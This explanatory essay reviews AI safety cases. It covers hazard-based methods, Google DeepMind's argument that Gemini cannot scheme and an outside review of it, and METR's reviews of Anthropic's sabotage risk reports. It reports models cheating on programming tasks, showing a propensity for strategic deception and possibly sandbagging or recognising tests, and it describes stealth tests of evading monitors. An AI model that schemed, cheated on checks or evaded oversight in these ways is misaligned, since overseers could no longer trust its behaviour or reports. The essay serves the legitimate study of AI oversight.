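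Adelard's notation allows authors to leave out the argument when the reasoning is obvious, but here it is far from obvious. All three pieces of evidence concern what the company would do after a new attack appeared, so they cannot show that no new attack will appear. They could support the narrower claim that the company would stop a new kind of attack before it did serious damage. The author would then have to argue that the company can react faster than the damage spreads. Goemans and colleagues themselves warned that harm might come too quickly for monitoring to help, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

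Barrett and colleagues later wrote out steps of this kind, and their estimates implied that the developer would probably not complete them in time. Because the template omits such steps, a reader could easily take the emergency plan as a reason for confidence.

### Controlling a hazard from design onward

Feakins and colleagues instead propose ordinary risk management, with the safety case as a record of it. The developer defines the system and its setting and lists the events that could cause harm. It then eliminates or reduces each hazard, and the risk owner accepts or rejects the remaining risk. The table shows how these steps would have applied to Larkfield if it had started them before training its model.

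| Step | What Larkfield might have recorded |
|---|---|
| Identify the hazardous event | A novice uses the model to break into an office network |
| Eliminate the hazard | Staff propose removing attack tutorials from the training data, but the model would still learn much of the same material from ordinary programming text |
| Reduce the risk | Remove the tutorials anyway, train the model to refuse, filter requests and withhold code execution from new customers |
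| Decide on the residual risk | The chief operating officer accepts the chance that someone gets past the filter, on stated conditions |
| Keep watching | Anyone who gets past the filter causes the company to reopen the entry |

The first step, deciding what counts as a hazard, is difficult. A model that has learned the wrong goal may only flatter its users, or it may do something disastrous. Feakins and colleagues ask whether the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, so their analysis excludes psychological harm from a flattering chatbot. Khlaaf and West (2025) note in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that governments have yet to agree on acceptable levels of risk for AI, whereas analysts of nuclear systems helped to establish such levels during the Cold War.

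Safeguards can bring risks of their own, which the risk owner also has to accept. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more likely to refuse dangerous requests, but can also make it more likely to tell people what they want to hear.

Engineers keep a hazard log, which lists each hazard, what remains to be done about it and who has to do it. Feakins and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to keep one because they already publish evaluations and system cards. That seems generous, because a system card reports how a model did on its tests, and readers seldom learn from it which employee has to fix a problem or by when. A log also isn't enough by itself. BAE's engineers had listed the fire hazard that destroyed the Nimrod, but they handed over the log with that hazard still marked "Open".

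The safety argument then draws on the log. Feakins and colleagues give an example in GSN whose top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two hazardous events, a model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each, they argue separately that the developer controlled the risk during development, at deployment and afterwards, and attach published research as evidence.

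It is hard to show that the controls used in development worked. An aircraft engineer can calculate how much stronger a thicker wing spar will be. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which extra training reduced scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. But the researchers knew this only because they tested the model after training it, so an argument about design still depends on a test that a model might recognise and try to pass. Bloomfield and Rushby had already explained that this is because nobody designed the inside of a language model the way engineers design a wing. Starting early is still worthwhile, because a developer can act on a bad result much more cheaply before it has built a product around the model.

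### The system around the model

A year earlier Habli, who wrote the York critique with two others, had helped to write a broader proposal. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety arguments should be balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against values such as fairness and privacy, an integrated one connects technical claims to the people and organisations using the system, and a grounded one builds on established safety practice.

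Habli and colleagues object to treating a model's capability as a hazard in itself. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds is whether a model would significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. People would come to harm only if the non-expert also wanted to hurt them and could get the materials. The threshold therefore contains assumptions about society, which Habli and colleagues want developers to separate from claims about the model.

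Their structure puts an ethical argument at the top, supported by arguments about each system that uses AI and then about the models inside it. One example is a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires. The main hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. Engineers derive requirements from this hazard, so testers know what to measure and why it matters: the detection service must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite captures.

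Another example comes from intensive care, where nurses sometimes give a drug before the doctor has written the prescription because the patient cannot wait. An AI system that required the prescription first could delay treatment, even if all its recommendations were correct. Testing the model on its own would not reveal this problem.

This works well when the system has a specific job. A general-purpose chatbot has millions of users who want different things, and nobody can derive a figure like 200 metres for all of them. For these models, Habli and colleagues rely on evaluations, audits and red teams, and point to AI researchers' early templates and sketches, which are part of a literature they later criticised. Their method is therefore more useful to a hospital that buys a model than to the company that trains it.

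### Borrowing from other industries

According to Feakins and colleagues, the basic argument for AI safety cases is that safety-critical industries use them and have techniques that would be useful for AI, so AI developers should use them too. If developers do not adopt those techniques, the conclusion no longer follows, and they should call the evidence they present at release something else.

The safety engineers are right that developers cannot claim the reputation of safety cases without following the practice that earned it. Clymer and colleagues introduce the safety case as a method used in six British industries, and Buhl and colleagues mention nuclear power and aviation, so readers will reasonably assume that an AI safety case involves similar work. Goemans and colleagues were more cautious, and wrote that the wider literature offers a basic method but does not necessarily transfer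 well to frontier AI. A safety case that developers start at release is less like good practice in those industries than like the safety case for the Nimrod, which engineers began more than thirty years after the aircraft entered service.

But Buhl and colleagues also had reasons that do not depend on what nuclear engineers do. Writing an argument down is not a reason to believe it, but it makes gaps easier to find and shows which conclusions are in doubt when a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong. For example, the York critics could identify the gap under C2.2 only because Goemans and colleagues had drawn a diagram.

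The record of other industries also supports Feakins and colleagues less strongly than they suggest. Habli had already acknowledged the lack of empirical evidence that safety cases work, and in the BIG paper he and his colleagues say that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible. Nobody has shown that safety cases started at the design stage prevent more accidents than those written at the end, so the argument for starting early rests on good engineering judgement.

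They would also need someone with the power to block a release. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate a plant. An AI company could follow every step that Feakins and colleagues recommend, fail to make a convincing argument, and still release the model.

### Whether arguing for safety clouds judgement

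Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, expects companies to do that. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) argues that if a company would carry on regardless, asking its researchers for a safety case mainly has "bad epistemic effects". The researchers would be trying to show that the model is safe, under pressure to make the company look good, so they would think less clearly about whether it is. This is Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, made worse because the researchers know that failing to make the case will not stop the release.

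He would rather have companies publish a risk report that gathers the evidence on both sides. It would cover incidents, security failures, broken commitments, interviews with employees and risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out, but it would not have to state how large the risk is. He argues that people disagree so much about the dangers of AI that they need the evidence more than the company's conclusion. He also says outside experts with no financial ties to the company should review the report and comment on anything the company has removed from the public version.

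Greenblatt himself raises a serious objection to this, which is that companies can avoid looking for bad news, so evidence may be scarce. If the burden of proof is on the developer, scarce evidence means it has failed to show its model is safe and should stop, but if everyone is looking for evidence of danger, the same shortage can be taken as a reason to continue. He agrees that the burden should be on developers. But he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and he doubts that people would take strong action just because a company's safety case was poor. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where others could criticise it.

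Greenblatt has no data on how either document affects its authors, and he concedes that a company could play down the danger in a risk report too. One reader who replied to his post doubted that a different name would persuade anybody to write more about extreme dangers. Another, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy, said the situation would be quite different if someone actually evaluated safety cases and could stop research when safety was in doubt. That seems right, and it explains much of the disagreement. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs an argument to accept or reject, while outsiders who cannot stop the release have more use for the evidence.

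Feakins and colleagues treat Greenblatt as an ally, because a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. That practice addresses his complaint about evidence but not the one about motive, because an engineer who starts arguing for a system's safety at the design stage has even longer to become attached to the conclusion.

An informal survey asked researchers by email whether people working on AI governance should make safety cases a priority. It included only two replies, one of them anonymous, and took other opinions from published work, so it is weak evidence of what most experts think. The anonymous expert answered "probably yes", because developers want to release systems that may be unsafe and should have to justify doing so. Clymer, whose paper had helped to start the field, now preferred risk reports for the near term. He said that safety cases take more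 work and set a stricter barrier for developers, which makes political support harder to win.

Clymer nevertheless disagreed with Greenblatt about how writing a safety case affects the writer. He expected most of the value of writing one to come from clearer thinking. It had drawn his own attention to faults that are too rare to find in tests but could still be catastrophic in use.

Bowman gives him some support. While working on Anthropic's report, which argued that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low, the team found a fault in the company's file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the routes to disaster they were studying. Greenblatt thought that arguing for low risk would discourage people from looking for problems. This is one team's account of its own work, and it cannot include problems the team missed.

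## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders can look for problems that a developer's own team missed, but only if the developer publishes its argument. Google DeepMind did this in May 2025, when Phuong and colleagues argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). They drew the argument as a diagram and released the tests behind it. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published a critique, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

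### What a scheming model would need

Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe damage, even if it did not share its developers' aims. They did not try to show that it shared those aims, which would have been harder. They considered three things a model with different aims might do while working inside the company: sabotage code, sabotage research, or push people into bad decisions.

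They argued that the model would need two abilities to cause severe harm in any of these ways. The first was basic situational awareness, meaning that it could work out and use relevant facts about where and how it was running. The second was enough stealth to evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

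If harm requires both situational awareness and stealth, it is enough to show that the model lacks one of them. Phuong and colleagues used eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In many of the awareness tests, the model had to notice that one of its own settings was holding it back and change it to finish the task. In the stealth tests, it had to pursue a forbidden goal without arousing suspicion.

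Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model passed two of the eleven awareness tests and two of the five stealth tests. It failed all fifty attempts at eight of the awareness tests but did about as well as people on two of the stealth tests. Phuong and colleagues concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. They expected this to hold for its immediate successors over the next four months.

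Phuong and colleagues also recorded doubts about their own argument. A model might act too fast for its overseers, have more chances to do harm than any employee, or write code that no human could follow. A company might supervise it less closely than its staff, because supervision costs money and people cannot check everything a model produces. The tests might be harder than real sabotage or too different from it. The model might also have done worse than it could, on purpose or because the testers had not brought out its full ability. Few people had taken the tests for comparison, so the researchers advised taking the human scores "with a pinch of salt".

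### Six reviewers, one day a week

Stephen Barrett led this review, having earlier led the attempt to put numbers on Goemans and colleagues' template. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Some had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind explained what it meant by the top-level claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

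The reviewers studied Assurance 2.0. Each then read the paper alone and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not adopt one another's views. As a group, they examined the safety case's purpose and scope and checked its logic. They then modelled the system, worked out how it might cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was unsafe.

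Many of the problems the team reported were already in its pooled notes from the first reading, which each member had done alone. The more experienced members had spotted more of them. The later steps mostly turned these early doubts into arguments that other people could check. At the end, the team went back to its first notes and found a few good points it had not developed. One was that the safety case considered only whether the model could scheme, not whether it was inclined to.

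The reviewers credit Assurance 2.0 with revealing the problems. Their claim is hard to judge, because nobody reviewed the same safety case without it, and Robin Bloomfield, one of its two inventors, helped design the review. The review is better evidence that outsiders can find serious gaps from public documents alone.

### A claim about an unspecified system

The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to make a decision. They brainstormed fourteen purposes it might have had, including supporting a decision to deploy the model and heading off regulation.

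Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm". In a separate paper, Google DeepMind had written that society should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that until society does so, the company has to give its own definition, because outsiders cannot review a safety claim whose main term is undefined. Barrett and colleagues' own threshold was a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties.

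The top-level claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was also broader than the argument for it, which covered only scheming. A misaligned model might instead do damage openly, or by pursuing a badly learned goal that it did not try to hide.

The safety case also did not specify which system it covered. It might have covered only the language model, or also the software that gives the model tools, memory and permission to act. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

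The reviewers therefore drew their own model of the system, with eleven components that included the people who assign and approve its work. They say the company tested only one of these, the language model. That is slightly unfair, because the company ran the model in its tests as an agent that could read files and change settings. But the reviewers are right that nobody had shown that this setup resembled the one employees would use.

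In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case would come with a hazard log and a target for reducing each risk. Phuong and colleagues described three kinds of sabotage informally, without rating how severe each could be or arguing that the list was complete. Google DeepMind may have had a fuller analysis that it did not publish.

Phuong and colleagues had already identified ten of the twenty defeaters on the reviewers' published list, and they deserve credit for writing them down. But a developer that leaves a doubt unresolved has to explain how large the remaining risk is and why it is acceptable. They explained neither, so readers could not tell why they thought their conclusion still held.

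The safety case depended on the model lacking certain abilities, but the company was also trying to improve some of them, because a model that understands its situation and plans well is a better assistant. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify which test results or changes in behaviour would invalidate it, since four months was only a guess at how long it would stay valid.

### Two accidents and an assumption about employees

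The high bar for stealth depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In the diagram, Phuong and colleagues labelled the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers looked for that evidence and found only a short paragraph drawing the comparison with employees.

The reviewers responded to the premise by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. One estimate put the possible cost to the British economy at up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither accident required deception. Each company had access to an important system, and the usual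 checks did not stop the mistake.

Knight Capital is a weak counterexample because its loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike does refute the premise as worded. Phuong and colleagues could reply that they meant deliberate sabotage, which is harder in one respect than causing an accident, because a saboteur has to hide their intent. But if an honest mistake can pass every check and do that much damage, someone who makes the same change on purpose may need only moderate stealth. The reviewers briefly mention a third case, at the bank Société Générale, which is arguably more relevant because a trader there hid unauthorised bets that lost the bank billions of euros.

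The reviewers' own analysis of how Gemini could cause harm also found routes that need neither of the two abilities. For example, an engineer might give a coding agent too much access and approve a change that looks harmless but later brings down a cloud service that hospitals and airlines rely on. The agent would not have to hide anything or know where it was running. The reviewers rated such accidents as moderately plausible unless the company had further protections. They based this rating on judgement and did not report any such accident at Google.

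Showing that the model lacks one of the two abilities is not enough unless it needs both to do harm. A model with little situational awareness could still do harm if its instructions contained the information it needed. The reviewers recommended that the company show the model lacks both abilities.

### Eleven tests that were closer to three

The reviewers weighed the test results using the likelihood comparison that Assurance 2.0 recommends. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth, or situational awareness, on these tasks, but only weak support for the broader claims that it lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use.

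One reason was that nine of the eleven awareness tests had the same solution, which was to notice a restriction and edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail all nine for a reason unrelated to awareness, such as giving up too early. Each test mostly took place in a single session, whereas a model in daily use might learn about its surroundings gradually from its memory and instructions.

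The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests provided real evidence. In these, the model had to cover its tracks or get forbidden content past an automatic monitor, and a stealthy model should have done much better than Gemini did. A third test also required long-term planning, so a model that planned poorly would fail it however stealthy it was. The reviewers counted the other two, on which Gemini had roughly matched people, as weak evidence against the company's claim.

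The reviewers found weighing the evidence less useful than the rest of their work. Thinking through each test helped the two people who did it to understand the evidence, but their ratings "were not directly useful". The reviewers did not publish numerical likelihood ratios, because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests were not independent. They also did not estimate their confidence in the top-level claim, because they had not found the argument sound. They recommend weighing evidence like this only if there is time.

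### Three counter-cases

In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby proposed counter-cases, by which they meant arguments that a safety case's top-level claim is false. Barrett and colleagues argued only that the safety case had failed to show that Gemini wouldn't cause severe harm, which is easier than arguing that it would.

In one counter-case, the reviewers object to the company's reliance on tests. The tests record only what the model did, so they cannot distinguish a model that is unaware of its situation from one that is aware but chose not to act. The company had not ruled out sandbagging, and it gave no argument that behavioural tests are enough evidence for such a serious claim. The reviewers add that safety-critical industries often require a failure probability of around one in a billion, which nobody can establish by testing a system from the outside. This is true, but nobody has set such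 a figure for AI models, and a developer could fall well short of it and still have good reasons for confidence.

Another counter-case concerns human oversight. The safety case assumes that the company will supervise AI at least as well as it supervises people, but does not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut it down. People who check large volumes of machine output get tired and start to trust it. Copies of one model may also all make the same mistake, which a team of employees is less likely to do. The reviewers add that oversight may be circular, because Google uses Gemini to help write software, potentially including the programs that monitor and test later versions of Gemini.

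In the remaining counter-case, the reviewers argue that no test of a product can replace assurance of the process and organisation behind it. Product assurance is evidence about the thing itself, such as a test score. Process assurance is evidence about how people built, tested and changed it. Organisational assurance is evidence that the company has competent staff, listens to them and lets somebody say no. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices require all three. The reviewers describe four ways in which a safety case built on test scores alone can fail:

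| What is missing | How a good test score can then mislead |
|---|---|
| Control over changes | The company tests one version of the model and deploys another |
| Checks on the testing software | A bug, or the model itself, may have altered the results |
| Governance | Managers under commercial pressure relax the oversight that the argument assumes |
| Competence and safety culture | Nobody qualified questions a weak threshold or a thin human comparison before the company relies on it |

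Google DeepMind's own documents show that the concern about changes is realistic. The company updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 but did not repeat the stealth and awareness tests, reasoning that the March version had scored low enough for the new one to be safe. In November, it ran the tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and expected the released version to perform similarly, because more general tests had found no material change in capability. Both decisions may well have been reasonable, but the safety argument then depends on how well those general tests detect a change in stealth, which a stealth score cannot establish.

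This is the most important of the three counter-cases, because better tests would not answer it. The Nimrod's safety case went wrong largely because of how people handled it. This counter-case is also the easiest to answer on paper. A company could respond with a training policy, an organisation chart and a statement about its culture without showing that anybody had ever stopped a release. The reviewers seem aware of this, since they want evidence that the safety case is helping people in the company to understand the risks, and they warn against treating it as a "compliance deliverable".

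### Research paper or reason to deploy

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard they would apply to a decision to deploy a model. Much of their criticism matters less if Phuong and colleagues were only trying out a method, because researchers do not need a hazard log to publish an argument. The reviewers also acknowledged that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field, and they praised the paper's unusual openness about its reasoning.

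The dates suggest that the safety case was research rather than a basis for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in late March 2025, and the safety case came out in May. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had still not published a model card for it. In the card it later published, Google explained that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that the new one would stay below its danger thresholds. An internal council made the release decisions, but nothing in the card indicates that the council considered the safety case, though it might have seen a draft.

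The company's policies support the same reading. In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the thresholds for misalignment were "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and had no explicit criteria for accepting risk. In a post that month, Google DeepMind (2025) said it reviews safety cases when a model reaches a critical capability level, where the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached one, so the framework did not call for a safety case for that model.

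Two months later, however, the company relied on the argument. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. The company's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter such deception, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was "insufficiently capable of stealth and situational awareness". They drew on the safety case's tests, of which Gemini 3 Pro had passed three of eleven for situational awareness and one of four for stealth. In the same report, the company called this approach exploratory and again set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

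The 2025 paper can fairly be defended as exploratory, but this later use of it cannot. When a company cites an argument to explain why a worrying test result does not matter, it is using that argument as a safety case, and the doubts about the argument need answers.

A related weakness is that the company requires a safety case only for models that have reached a critical level. The judgement that a model is still below that level is itself an inability argument, and if it is wrong, nobody writes the safety case that should have caught the mistake.

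### What the company did next

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) appeared on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. It replaced the illustrative thresholds for misalignment with a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. When a model reaches this level, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses, and may consider how the model tends to behave and what defences are in place. This covers several things the reviewers found missing. But the new level has almost the same wording as one of the old critical levels, and the framework does not require a safety case when a model reaches a tracked level.

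The new framework's governance section is a single paragraph that names no person or committee. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the tracked levels but called this section "thin", and noted that the company still relied on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

Researchers at the company later tested whether its models are inclined to scheme. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models opportunities to misbehave during coding tasks in the company's real research software. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to act independently or gave them a hidden goal. These tests are more relevant to internal deployment than artificial puzzles are, although Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work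 (July 2026)*, guessed that such tests would probably miss a very competent schemer.

Shah and Farquhar, who work on the company's safety team, also wrote that their team had helped add monitoring to AI agents used inside Google. They still presented the stealth and awareness tests as a way to assess what a model could do without monitoring and whether it could evade a monitor. Their summary does not mention the outside review. A version of Google DeepMind's frontier safety web page that already included the April 2026 framework listed only one full safety report, the one for Gemini 3 Pro. The company's list of model cards dates the card for a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to February 2026.

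### What the reviewers asked for

Several of the review's recommendations would make it harder to produce a safety case that is only a formality. A developer should state which decision the document supports, or say that it is research. It should identify the parts of the argument it trusts least, and the results or changes that would overturn the conclusion. If it keeps some evidence secret, it should say that the evidence exists, explain what it contributes to the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

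A developer that relies on human oversight should give reviewers logs and examples of near misses so they can check that the oversight happened. Reviewers should work out the dangers for themselves before reading the developer's list. Otherwise they are likely to overlook dangers the list omits.

Barrett and colleagues also recommend publishing a safety case under the company's name rather than those of individual employees, so that critics can attack the argument without seeming to attack a colleague. This is sensible for authorship, but it could leave no individual accountable for the decision. Haddon-Cave's duty holders were named individuals for that reason. A company can publish the argument under its own name and still identify the executive who accepted the residual risk.

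More contact with Google DeepMind would have saved the reviewers time. They spent much of their effort reconstructing material the company may already have had, such as a description of the system. With regular contact, they could have sent the safety case back in the first few weeks and asked for what was missing.

Speed matters because safety cases for AI models go out of date quickly. The review took three months, and Phuong and colleagues had expected their conclusion to last for about four. Reviewers who started on the day of publication would have had about a month left for their findings to influence a decision about the models the paper covered. The review appeared eleven months after the paper, and by then the company had released Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reviewers left open whether a team could work faster, or should join while the developer is still building the model.

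## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them, 2025 to 2026

Barrett and colleagues had to reconstruct much of Google DeepMind's reasoning from published documents. Anthropic has also let an outside reviewer, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), read unpublished material. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models.

### The pilot report

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice for documents that its safety framework might later require. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not quite negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

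Anthropic considered nine routes to disaster, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. It gave three general reasons to think all nine were less likely: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. The evidence came from capability tests, an audit of the model's behaviour and experience of the model in use.

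According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of its own internal review and sample data from its audits. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR would otherwise have had to take on trust. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. It had completed only one interview by publication, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistency.

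One item on the checklist concerned the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. If training has rewarded a model for reasoning that looks harmless, such reasoning is weaker evidence that the model is harmless. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had seen only the finished report would have had no reason to ask for them.

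METR agreed with the conclusion and thought the redactions were justified, but it disputed some of the reasoning. For example, Anthropic had taken the fact that people could easily trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, since a model can be both gullible and capable. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because the company would then use it less. METR replied that such a model might accept being used less to keep researchers from noticing what it could do.

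An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones. The published version lists three significant and nine minor issues, largely because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. As a result, readers could not see most of what had been wrong with the original report. To address this, METR published assessments of both the original and revised texts in its next two reviews, and advised readers to rely on the assessment of the original.

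### Claude Opus 4.6

The next report, dated 11 February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, but its argument had changed because the model could do much longer tasks. It now argued that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found no evidence of any, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. It added that the model's limited ability to plan, together with the company's safeguards, made ambitious harm very difficult.

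For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR read five passages omitted from the public version of the report and asked more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but rated itself uncertain about one of the four supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals from the assessment.

METR's main objection was that the model might have recognised the tests. Many of the scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often Opus 4.6 noticed this or whether it behaved differently when it did. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that did not fit well with the company's account of a well-behaved model. While measuring how long a software task each model could handle, it had found nineteen attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for its predecessor. The two sets of tests differed, so this is a rough comparison,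 and cheating at programming is very different from sabotage. But an assessment that misses minor misbehaviour may also miss more serious misbehaviour.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do by itself. The company relied mostly on a survey of sixteen employees. METR wanted predictions that could turn out false, such as which long tasks the model would fail.

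During this correspondence, Anthropic disclosed that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments.

After Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not specified which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR kept its objections about test recognition, the survey and a missing condition. The pilot report's conclusion had depended partly on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. The new report omitted this condition, and METR wanted it back because one of the eight routes to disaster involved other developers.

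METR also acknowledged that its agreement rested partly on evidence from outside the report, namely that Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for weeks without a major incident. METR would have been less confident without that evidence.

### Sixteen employees

Later that February, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a broader document covering several kinds of danger. METR reviewed the section on automated research and published its review in May. That section addresses the risk that a model able to do research without people could rapidly advance a dangerous technology, including AI itself. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models.

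METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* goes through the argument, which has four steps:

| Anthropic's step | METR's response |
|---|---|
| No employee surveyed thinks Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher | One employee never answered the question, and the lowest answer on offer was "less than 50%" |
| The model therefore cannot fully automate AI research, or come very close | True, but the survey is weak evidence for it |
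| AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields | Probably true, but it needs an argument |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low | True, but a model could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it |

Anthropic surveyed employees because its models had begun to get top marks on most of its automated tests, so those tests could no longer show the limits of the models' abilities. It asked sixteen employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible.

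Anthropic then messaged those five directly to ask what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the Risk Report, it wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But it told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic considered that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

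One answer out of sixteen would hardly change anybody's estimate of the risk, but the error matters because it favored the reassuring conclusion. Five of the sixteen respondents had given an answer that should have worried the company, yet the number in the report was zero. Anthropic questioned only those five, although some of the other eleven might also have misunderstood the threshold. NASA's managers were similarly one-sided before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. METR rated the problem with the survey as minor because it saw summaries of the follow-up messages and found no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure.

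The answer options were a worse problem. The most reassuring one an employee could tick was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. Even if all sixteen employees had ticked it, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any figure.

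Employees could also infer the expected answer from the survey's wording. Anthropic stated in the opening lines that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and it put the most important question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted whether people can judge such things accurately, citing its own 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. The trial supports METR's point about accuracy, though an error of that kind would have led Anthropic's staff to overrate the model.

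Even if every employee was right that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, Anthropic's conclusion would not follow, because this would rule out only one version of the hazard and the conclusion covered all of them. A model could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people only decided what to study next. Research would not be fully automated, but progress could become far faster, and the dangers Anthropic had described could still arise.

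### A correct conclusion that the report did not establish

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. But METR called Anthropic's evidence for the conclusion "inadequate", and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the original report.

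The purpose of a risk report is to help people notice when a model poses a risk, so a report can fail even when its conclusion is right. If Opus 4.6 had been capable of replacing researchers, the same survey and follow-up messages could easily have produced the same reassuring sentence. By Bloomfield and Rushby's likelihood ratio, such a result is almost no evidence, whether or not the conclusion is true. A team can therefore produce paper safety even about a system that is perfectly safe.

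METR's additional evidence from months of uneventful public use could reassure a reviewer in May, but nobody had it when Anthropic decided to release the model in February. The release in effect served as the test. This did no harm with Opus 4.6, but if the model had been dangerous, the equivalent evidence would have been an accident. Each time a weak method gives the right answer, the people who use it also have more reason to trust it, as happened with the Nimrod's flying record.

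Most readers have not run their own tests, so they need a report to show what its own evidence supports. A defender of the company could reply that readers are free to combine the report with whatever else they know, as METR did, but that is reasonable only for readers who have run their own tests.

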